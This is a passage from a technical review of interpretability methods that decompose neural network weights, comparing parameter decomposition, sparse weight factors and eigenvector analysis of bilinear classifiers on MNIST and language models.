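The sufficiency test is also easy to pass when the rest of the model stays intact. With factors made from weights alone, three units preserved 96% of the score on one task, perhaps partly because the task hardly depends on this matrix. Results were mixed when the whole layer was replaced, which is what transcoders are normally used for.

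Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their units are not unique and can change with the starting point, the text sample and the number of nonzero entries allowed. They describe the circuits as explanations that hold for a given task and procedure.

### Five directions in two dimensions

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reason that if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue somewhere in its weights, removing those weights should make no difference on inputs unrelated to the sky. They look for components that are as simple as possible, with each input needing as few of them as possible. The shortest description of what the network does on each input would have these properties.

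Their first test uses a toy model that squeezes five features through two dimensions and reconstructs them:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

Training on inputs with few active features can arrange the five columns of $W$ as a regular pentagon. If the columns have length one, neighbouring columns have a dot product of 0.31 and the others −0.81. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, $W^\top Wx$ is $(1,\,0.31,\,-0.81,\,-0.81,\,0.31)$. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU then leave $(0.69,0,0,0,0)$, which is the right feature at a reduced size. (Longer columns would correct the size.)

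The known mechanisms are five rank-one matrices that add up to $W$. Each keeps one column of $W$ and is zero elsewhere. If the matrix for column 1 replaces $W$ in both places, the output for this input is still $(0.69,0,0,0,0)$, so one component is enough.

The SVD cannot find this solution because $W$ has rank two and therefore only two singular components. In the pentagon, the two singular values are equal, so even those components are arbitrary.

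The five components have output directions that depend on each other, since they lie in two dimensions, but the five matrices are linearly independent because each fills a different column. The weights alone give no reason to prefer this split to a split into two, but the data does. An input with one active feature needs only one column but generally needs both singular components. If all five features were always active, every input would need all five columns, and the split into two would use fewer components. The "known" mechanisms therefore depend on the network's sparse inputs as well as the network itself.

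### From gradients to random ablation

Braun and colleagues find the components by training them with three losses. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $P_c$ the components (each a full set of weights), and $f_\theta(x)$ the output. The losses are

$$\Big\|\theta-\sum_cP_c\Big\|^2,\qquad D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big),\qquad \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_m|\lambda_{cm}|^p$$

up to averaging. The first makes the components add up to the weights. For the second, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for $x$, adds up only the top $k$ components to get $\kappa(x)$, and measures the difference $D$ between the two outputs. The third keeps components simple. It sums the singular values $\lambda_{cm}$ of each active component's matrices, raised to a power $p$ below 1, which favours low rank. With $p=0.5$, for example, singular values of 1 and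 0 cost 1, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 1.41.

In the pentagon model, this method recovered the five directions almost perfectly, but the components were about 11% too small. Braun and colleagues call training in this setting very brittle, and they had to change how they computed the gradients to make it work.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with the earlier method, two of them from the team's own experience of using it. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The result is sensitive to settings, especially $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. Gradients can also give poor estimates of the effect of removing a component. In the pentagon model, for example, multiplying component 1 by $m$ changes the first output to $\mathrm{ReLU}(m^2-0.31)$. The slope at $m=1$ is 2, so the predicted fall from removing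 the component is 2, but the actual fall is 0.69.

Their replacement splits each matrix into rank-one components $u_cv_c^\top$. For the GPT-2 matrix above, such a component takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for a full copy. A small auxiliary network predicts each component's importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies every component by a random mask:

$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\ \text{random between 0 and 1}$$

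A component with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can be scaled by any factor from 0 to 1. One loss trains the components to sum to the weights. Two more penalise changes in the output when components are randomly masked, one with all layers masked together and the other with one layer masked at a time. A fourth loss, the sum of $g_c(x)^p$, pushes every importance towards zero. There is no separate loss for simplicity because every component has rank one.

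For the input with only feature 1 active and importances $(1,0,0,0,0)$, feature 2's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.31\,m_2-0.31)$. This is zero for every mask $m_2$ between 0 and 1, and the other inactive features' outputs also stay at zero. If $g_1$ fell to 0.5, the mask $m_1$ could be 0.5, and the first output would drop from 0.69 to $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.25-0.31)=0$. Training therefore keeps $g_1$ high while the other four importances fall.

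The results on toy models improved. The table gives the average cosine similarity between true and recovered directions, followed by the ratio of their sizes:

| Toy model | Gradient method | Random ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra identity matrix | failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
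| 40 in 10, with an extra identity matrix | failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

The models with an identity matrix in the middle test whether the method splits a single mechanism into many. A transcoder could keep dividing such a layer into more specialised units. Random ablation found only two components for the two-dimensional identity matrix, although 20 were available. Almost every input needs the whole matrix, and the components have to add up to it.

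The "known" mechanisms of a toy model can be less certain than the table suggests. Another toy model computes 100 functions with 50 ReLU neurons. Both methods split its input weights into 100 components, one per function. The gradient method also split the output weights into roughly 100, whereas random ablation found 50 components that act together as one block. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which answer to expect. They concluded from the random ablation result that the gradient method's answer was wrong and came from a bad choice of $k$. They had good reasons, including a closer match to the network's computations, but they also used random ablation's own result to help decide what the right answer was.

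The new method is also still sensitive to the weight on the importance loss. When that weight was too low, many components responded to one feature, and when it was too high, importances fell well below 1 and the reconstruction got worse.

### Ablation chosen to do damage

Random masks can miss errors that cancel on average. For example, if 50 supposedly unimportant components each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1, their total contribution is zero. Random masks typically change this total by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 negative components changes it by 5. An adversary would find that combination, which random sampling would almost never produce.

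*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., 2026) added adversarial ablation. Gradient ascent finds the masks that change the output most, within the range that the importances allow, and training then reduces that change. The method requires every set of components that includes the important ones to give the original output. Random masks remain as a second test.

Two other changes matter for the meaning of a component. An extra matrix $\Delta$ in each layer holds whatever the rank-one components leave out, so the sum is always exact, and a penalty keeps $\Delta$ small. A further loss penalises components that are active often, at a slightly more than proportional rate. Rank one alone does not guarantee simplicity, because two mechanisms that write the same output can merge:

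$$u\,v_1^\top+u\,v_2^\top=u\,(v_1+v_2)^\top$$

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ matter for different inputs, each 10% of the data, the merged component is active on 20%. A penalty proportional to how often components are active would total the same whether or not they were merged, but the steeper penalty is lower when they stay separate. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that this penalty or their other losses are the best choice.

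They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting its 24 weight matrices into roughly 10,000 components, or about 400 per matrix. They report that the components are about as interpretable as the units of transcoders and that the method splits features less. Many components in the attention layers span several attention heads, so a head-by-head analysis would have divided them. They also used their understanding of the components to edit the model's emoticon predictions by hand. They object that a transcoder is a different function from the layer it imitates, so it gives little guidance on how to edit the weights. However, the earlier ablation results showed that a long enough adversarial search still breaks the decomposed model.

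### Whether there are unique mechanisms to find

Recovering five known directions is evidence that the method works when distinct mechanisms exist, but a trained language model may not have any. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts.

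*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) compared two full decompositions of the same language model from different random starts. The average best-match similarity was 0.48 for the output directions and 0.51 for the input directions, compared with 1.000 for the toy models.

Some of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. The identity matrix has no preferred directions, so two runs can split it into different parts that add up to the same matrix. If real mechanisms often have rank above one, their rank-one parts will likewise vary between runs while their sums stay the same. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group components into larger ones, but they rarely used it because the individual components were usually interpretable. Comparing the grouped components across runs would show how much of the disagreement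 is harmless.

### Decomposing only the part of interest

A full decomposition takes a lot of compute even for a small language model. Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce this by decomposing only the parts of the model used on a chosen set of inputs. In training, the rank-one components have to reproduce the output on these target inputs while an adversary weakens the leftover matrix $\Delta$. On all other text, $\Delta$ stays fully in place, so the method doesn't have to decompose anything irrelevant to the target inputs.

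The second stream is necessary because a small set of target inputs varies in only a few directions. Components fitted to those inputs alone would be arbitrary in all other directions, and removing one could have unpredictable effects on other inputs.

In the toy model with 100 functions, a decomposition aimed at three inputs found exactly the three expected components in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition. In the four-layer language model, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted CSS, the code that sets the style of web pages. They used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 components instead of 9,972. A model with only those components had a divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS, which is still noticeable, and at least 2 on other languages.

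The strongest test used a larger, 12-layer model. In Python, "import numpy as" usually continues with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The method found 248 components for these two prompts. Removing the components specific to one prompt erased its completion and had almost no effect on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, and the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". Training had not optimised for such swaps, and these were the only two pairs they tried, so this is good evidence that the components carry the association between each library and its abbreviation.

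They also point out that short memorised phrases are easy targets. If a network computes the same thing in two ways, the method could find one and leave the other in $\Delta$. Components from a narrow target describe only the part of a mechanism that the target uses, so they differ from those of a full decomposition.

### Tying components to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, respond to the uniqueness problem by using activations to choose among the many ways of splitting a matrix. They train a sparse autoencoder and a set of rank-one components together. Each autoencoder feature switches one component on or off:

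$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,u_c\,(v_c\cdot x),\qquad g_c=1\text{ if feature }c\text{ is active, otherwise }0$$

The two losses measure the error between $\hat y$ and the matrix's output $Wx$, and the autoencoder's error in reconstructing activations. A form of the TopK rule limits use to an average of 32 active components per token. A transcoder fits the same scheme, since each active unit multiplies an input direction by an output direction, but it uses one direction both to switch a unit on and to read the input.

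Cao and colleagues tested interpretability by giving a language model four passages that activate one component and one that activates another. Picking the odd one out at random succeeds 20% of the time. They decomposed one matrix in each of three language models:

| Method | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components tied to activations | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
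| Adversarial ablation | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Adversarial ablation with a local loss | 43% | 25% | 24% |

In the two larger models, components from adversarial ablation were no easier to recognise than chance. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the method's training signal, which comes from the model's final output and must pass back through many layers. Yan and colleagues had similar trouble on a single GPT-2 matrix, where the adversarial method did not get close enough to the original model's loss for a fair comparison, even after 1.6 billion tokens. It did once they trained it to copy the matrix's own output.

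Two independent failures are a serious reason to doubt that the method scales. But neither group developed the method, which is sensitive to its settings, and both applied it to one matrix at a time. Its developers decomposed all the matrices of a small model together.

Components tied to activations were also better for editing. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the components linked to one feature concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as well as removing random components did, compared with 0.9 times for adversarial ablation. The edits still changed other features much more than the target feature, with a target-to-other ratio of only 0.053.

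The method also has drawbacks. Cao and colleagues drop the losses that make components add up to the weights and withstand arbitrary ablations, because those losses had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Copying a matrix's output also treats all output directions alike, even those that later layers don't use. And if the autoencoder learns features that the network never uses, as Chughtai and Bushnaq warned it might, the components tied to those features will have the same flaw.

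### A convolutional image classifier

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) has the result closest to a digit classifier. It decomposes gradients instead of weights. The gradient with respect to the weights shows which weights matter for an input. For example, if a logit is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and only the first pixel is lit, its gradient is $(x_1,0)$, so changing $w_2$ would have no effect.

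For each image $x$, they pick another image at random and measure the divergence $D$ between the network's outputs for the two. They then compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the weights and approximate it with a few shared directions $v_c$, which they call subnetworks:

$$\nabla_\theta D\approx\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }k}s_c(x)\,v_c$$

The scores $s_c(x)$ are weighted sums of the gradient's entries. Training adjusts the weights in these sums and the directions together to reduce the error. Each direction has low rank, which saves memory. Unlike the components in parameter decomposition, the directions don't have to add up to the network's weights, and their signs are arbitrary.

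In the model with five features in two dimensions, the method found five directions almost parallel to the true ones, although the gradient error was 19%. In a harder toy model, whose ten mechanisms share weights, the error was 6.4%, and the coefficients calculated from the subnetworks matched the true ones well ($r^2=0.92$).

Chrisman and colleagues then decomposed one convolutional block of MobileNetV3-small, a compact classifier of photographs, into 100 subnetworks. The reconstruction error was 23%, and about 40% of the subnetworks were never active. Some of the others responded to animal faces, colours, backgrounds or particular objects, judging by the images they affected most. Many were harder to interpret than the subnetworks from a small language model, even though the language model's reconstruction error was higher, at 40%.

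They suspect that the subnetworks detect shapes that are hard to see in whole photographs, and that marking the relevant pixels would help. They also used little computing power and chose the settings almost arbitrarily, so a more careful attempt might do better. Gradients describe only small changes to the weights, which is a more basic worry. In a toy network that squares its inputs, moving the weights a long way along one subnetwork still mainly affected the right output, but other outputs began to change too. The evidence for MobileNetV3-small is mostly example images, which are too little to show that its subnetworks are separate mechanisms.

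## How the MNIST results compare with the other methods

The eigendecomposition by Pearce and colleagues is exact before truncation and starts from the pixels, and dropping most of the eigenvectors reduces accuracy only slightly. Most other methods lack at least one of these properties, usually because they work on ordinary networks.

| Method and network | What it factorises | Needs a special network | Exact before truncation | Cost of truncation or replacement | Parts to read | Strongest evidence of meaning |
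|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors, MNIST | Interaction matrix of each digit | Yes | Yes | Under 1 point of accuracy | 10 per digit | Recovered a known labelling rule |
| Quadratic fit, MNIST | Function of a ReLU network | No | No, misses under 5% of output variance | Not measured | 1 linear image and up to 784 eigenvectors per digit | Removing ten linear patterns left the network near chance |
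| ODT, SVHN | Whole stack of bilinear layers | Yes | Yes | None visible after removing 70% of dimensions | About 77 directions per connection | Patterns resemble digits |
| SVD, convolutional networks | One weight matrix | No | Yes, for that matrix | Not measured | One pair of patterns per singular value | Images that share a direction look alike |
| Tucker layer, MNIST | Weights of the hidden layer | Yes | No original to match | 2.6 points of accuracy | 10 shared images | None for single images |
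| NMF, photographs | Activations of one layer | No | Only with the leftover part | 2 to 5% of accuracy, with five classes | About 30 per class | People matched components 74% of the time (chance 20%) |
| Sparse final layer, photographs | Refits the last weight matrix | No | No, a new layer | 1.8 points of accuracy | 20 to 30 neurons per class | People predicted its choices 63% of the time (chance 33%) |
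| Sparse weight factors, GPT-2 | One weight matrix | No | No | Loss up by 0.0009 | 768 units | Four of six leading units in a year task respond to quantities |
| Parameter decomposition, language model | All weight matrices in its layers | No | Yes, with the leftover matrix | Loss up by 0.13 to 0.31 | 9,972 components, about 205 per token | Swapping output directions swapped two completions in a larger model |

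These drops in performance come from different tasks and measures, so we can't use them to rank the methods. Even drops in accuracy are hard to compare, because losing one point on MNIST increases the number of errors by about half, while losing 1.8 points on ImageNet increases it by only 7%. Tarasov and colleagues similarly complain that papers on tensor methods for language models use different baselines and datasets and tune each method separately, so a reported gain may come from the set-up.

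The methods also have different kinds of evidence that their parts are meaningful. Researchers have tested NMF and the sparse final layer with people, so these two have the best evidence that people can use the parts. Pearce and colleagues did not test their method with people, but they recovered a rule that someone else had chosen in advance, which neither of the other two methods has done.

The language-model methods produced more precise edits. Yan and colleagues used one of their sparse units to change how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of up is". The edit raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216 and barely changed the predictions for seven unrelated prompts, although an edit built directly from the model's activation on that prompt did better. The MNIST masks were much less selective, since they lowered accuracy across the test images.

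One MNIST eigenvector covers 1s of two different slants because its overlap with the input is squared, which removes the sign. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in parameter decomposition, where some rank-one components seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the overlap was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

### Comparisons on a shared network

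None of these studies applies two of the methods in the table to the same MNIST classifier. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* applies both ODT and an SVD of each layer to one SVHN classifier, but it compares how many dimensions the two methods need, not how readable their parts are. Pearce and colleagues come closest on MNIST, where they found the higher-order SVD no easier to interpret than separate eigenvectors. Belrose and Rigg compared a linear and a quadratic approximation of one ReLU network, but both belong to the same method.

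Comparisons on other networks suggest that the result would depend on the measure. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their language model at once with either parameter components or transcoders. At the same sparsity, the parameter components raised the loss less under all three ways of counting active parts. But they had trained the components to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained and tested both methods on matching objectives, the parameter components no longer had a clear advantage, though they still did better when the test objective differed from the training objective.

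A learned decomposition may also reflect its own training objective more than the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids this problem by studying models trained with most of their weights at zero. It asks a language model to describe the contexts linked to each remaining weight. Eigenvectors avoid part of the problem because calculating them requires no training or settings. However, they still depend on arbitrary choices, including the requirement that they be perpendicular and the noise and weight decay used to train the classifier.

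A bilinear classifier trained on a known rule would allow a fair test. One could split it separately into eigenvectors, its own neurons and parameter components. Each set would add up to the same classifier, so one could compare how many parts each needs to reveal the rule.

### How many numbers a reader faces

Ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits are 100 images of 784 pixels, or 78,400 numbers, plus 100 eigenvalues. Written out as a quadratic function of the pixels, the same classifier has 307,720 coefficients per digit. The table compares these counts with some simpler classifiers:

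| Description | Numbers | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 7,850 | 88 to 92% |
| Quadratic classifier on 40 principal components | about 39,600 | 96.7% |
| Ten eigenvectors per digit | 78,500 | over 97% |
| ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons | 79,400, before biases | about 97% |
| Bilinear classifier of width 300, as weights | 418,200 | about 98% |
| The same classifier, as products of pixels | 3,077,200 | about 98% |
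| Nearest neighbours, with all training images | 47,040,000 | 95.0% |

LeCun and colleagues' MNIST page gives the 88% for a linear classifier, along with the results for the quadratic classifier and the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. The 92% for logistic regression and the figure for the ReLU network come from the Fashion-MNIST benchmark. Training methods and tuning differ, so gaps of a percentage point or less are weak evidence that one method is better.

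Using ten eigenvectors per digit takes ten times as many numbers as a linear classifier and reduces the error rate from 8–12% to under 3%. The gain may be much smaller on images of clothing. Logistic regression reaches about 84% accuracy in the Fashion-MNIST benchmark, and the two-layer bilinear classifiers that Abohwo and Mosen trained reached 84.6%, though heavy training noise probably lowered that figure.

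The small ReLU network is an awkward comparison for the eigenvector method. It also consists of 100 images, has about the same accuracy, and needs no truncation. Each of its logits is even an exact sum with one term per image:

$$z_k=b_k+\sum_{a=1}^{100}p_{ka}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_a\cdot x+c_a)$$

Here $w_a$ is the image for neuron $a$, $c_a$ is its bias, and $p_{ka}$ is its weight for digit $k$. The eigenvectors' advantage is that each belongs to one digit, so explaining the logit for a 5 takes ten pictures. Explaining the same logit with ReLU neurons takes all 100, because each neuron can affect every digit. An interaction matrix can also merge many neurons into fewer patterns, which is generally impossible with ReLU neurons.

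A count of numbers is also a poor measure of the effort needed to understand a classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier has by far the most numbers, but its rule takes one sentence to explain. An eigenvector is much easier to read if the classifier was trained with noise, even though it has the same number of pixels as one from a classifier trained without noise.

### Whether MNIST is too easy

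Producing pictures of digits from MNIST requires very little. Suppose a classifier stores only the average image $m_k$ of each digit and picks the digit whose average is closest to the input $x$. Since

$$\|x-m_k\|^2=\|x\|^2-2\,m_k\cdot x+\|m_k\|^2$$

and the first term is the same for every digit, this is a linear classifier with the average images as its weights. Its ten pictures look like digits by construction. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* calls MNIST solvable with linear models, and the 40-component classifier suggests that even the quadratic part needs only a few dozen directions. The low rank that Pearce and colleagues found may therefore be partly a property of the images.

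On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a linear model reached 23% accuracy, while a classifier with a single bilinear layer reached 83.8%. About 20% of the test digits are 1s, so the linear model did little better than always answering 1. This is probably because house numbers can be lighter or darker than their background. Reversing an image's contrast, measured from mid-grey, reverses the sign of its overlap with a template. The same shape can therefore raise a linear classifier's score for a digit in one photograph and lower it in another, whereas the squared overlap, which a bilinear layer uses, is the same in both. The top eigenvectors still resemble digits on SVHN, so they are not just the templates that any linear classifier would find.

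However, training noise provides a stronger version of the objection. Suppose one trains a linear classifier by least squares and adds independent noise of variance $s^2$ to every pixel. The weights for digit $k$ are then

$$w_k=(\Sigma+s^2I)^{-1}\,\pi_k\,(m_k-m)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the pixels, $\pi_k$ is the share of images that show digit $k$, and $m$ is the average of all images. As the noise grows, $s^2I$ outweighs $\Sigma$, and $w_k$ approaches a multiple of $m_k-m$. Heavy noise therefore turns the weights into an average digit minus the overall average, whatever weights would have been most accurate.

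Something similar happens to a quadratic classifier with a constant but no linear terms. Its interaction matrix approaches a multiple of

$$M_k-M$$

where $M_k$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over images of digit $k$, and $M$ is the average over all images. These matrices come from the data alone. Positive eigenvectors of the difference show what images of the digit contain more of than other images do, and negative ones show what they contain less of. That is close to how Pearce and colleagues describe their eigenvectors. It also fits their finding that the noisiest training gave the most digit-like patterns and the lowest accuracy. Their classifiers used a different loss and moderate noise, so the match would only be approximate.

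This version of the objection also applies to SVHN, because reversing an image's contrast leaves $xx^\top$ unchanged. The simplest check would be to calculate the eigenvectors of $M_k-M$, which takes no training, and compare them with those of a trained classifier. Pearce and colleagues do not report this comparison. If the two sets were nearly identical, the pictures would reveal little about what a particular classifier had learned.

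The best reply is that Pearce and colleagues used a mask to exploit border patterns in a classifier trained without noise. An average digit has almost nothing at the border, so these patterns came from the classifier's training.

The hidden labelling rule provides a second reply. If the rule depends on the squared overlap with a target $t$, and the images follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the data-only method finds $\Sigma t$ instead of $t$. Nearby pixels tend to be similar, so $\Sigma t$ is a blurred version of the target. Pearce and colleagues found an eigenvector that matched the target by eye. Measuring whether it is closer to $t$ or to $\Sigma t$ would make this reply more precise by showing how much the classifier contributes beyond the image statistics.

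### Bilinear layers in language models

Pearce and colleagues also tested whether a few eigenvectors are enough in language models. They trained three models with bilinear layers, one with about 33 million parameters on children's stories and two with 162 and 335 million parameters on web text. A language model has no short list of meaningful outputs like the ten digits, so they trained sparse autoencoders and decomposed the interaction matrix for each autoencoder feature.

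A single eigenvector predicted a feature's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These are good results for so few components, but a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only 42% of the variance, and 0.75 for 56%. These figures also cover only inputs where the feature was active. Correlations were generally lower on other inputs, which the researchers attribute to noise. A feature's eigenvectors might therefore predict how strongly it responds without reliably predicting whether it responds.

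The correlation also depends heavily on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five wider autoencoders on one layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

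Early in training, the features fell into two groups, one with low correlations and one with high ones, but the low group disappeared as training continued. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as a hidden transition near convergence that barely shows in the reconstruction error. The average was still rising at the last step, so these features may be simpler than 0.59 suggests. The method also depends more on data here than it did on MNIST, because the choice of text and the length of the autoencoder's training affect which matrices one decomposes.

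There is also much more to read. The smallest model has a width of 512, and its autoencoders have four times as many features, so one layer has 2,048 features with 512 eigenvectors each, or more than a million in total. Keeping two per feature leaves 4,096, and none can be displayed as a picture. To read one, the researchers compared it with the features of another autoencoder on the layer's input. Belrose and Rigg suggest that having more eigenvectors than dimensions might help separate meanings that share a direction, as sparse autoencoders try to do.

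Bilinear layers increase these models' loss only slightly. In a six-layer model trained on the same amount of text with each design, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with a ReLU gate and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The gap almost disappears with equal training time because the bilinear layers were faster per step, but better-optimised code for the other designs could remove that speed advantage.

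It may be possible to convert an existing model to use bilinear layers. SwiGLU multiplies one linear map by a gate of the form $y\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta y)$. At $\beta=0$ the sigmoid always equals one half, so the gate is linear and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens, then trained it on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with the gate unchanged (about 5% higher perplexity). The gap was still shrinking when training ended, and they had tried only one schedule.

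In their survey of August 2026, Tarasov and colleagues call interpretability "the most promising" of the less developed uses of tensor methods in language models. They base this on three substantial lines of work: bilinear layers, a sparse autoencoder that adds products of features, and a way of writing a whole transformer as one tensor that depends on the input. They also warn that the factors of a decomposition do not automatically correspond to topics, grammatical roles or other meaningful variables. They consider bilinear layers the most far-reaching of the three, because these make interpretability part of a model's design, but also the most demanding, because they require pre-training from scratch. The TinyLlama result suggests that this may not be necessary, but that experiment measured only the converted model's loss, not whether its eigenvectors are readable.
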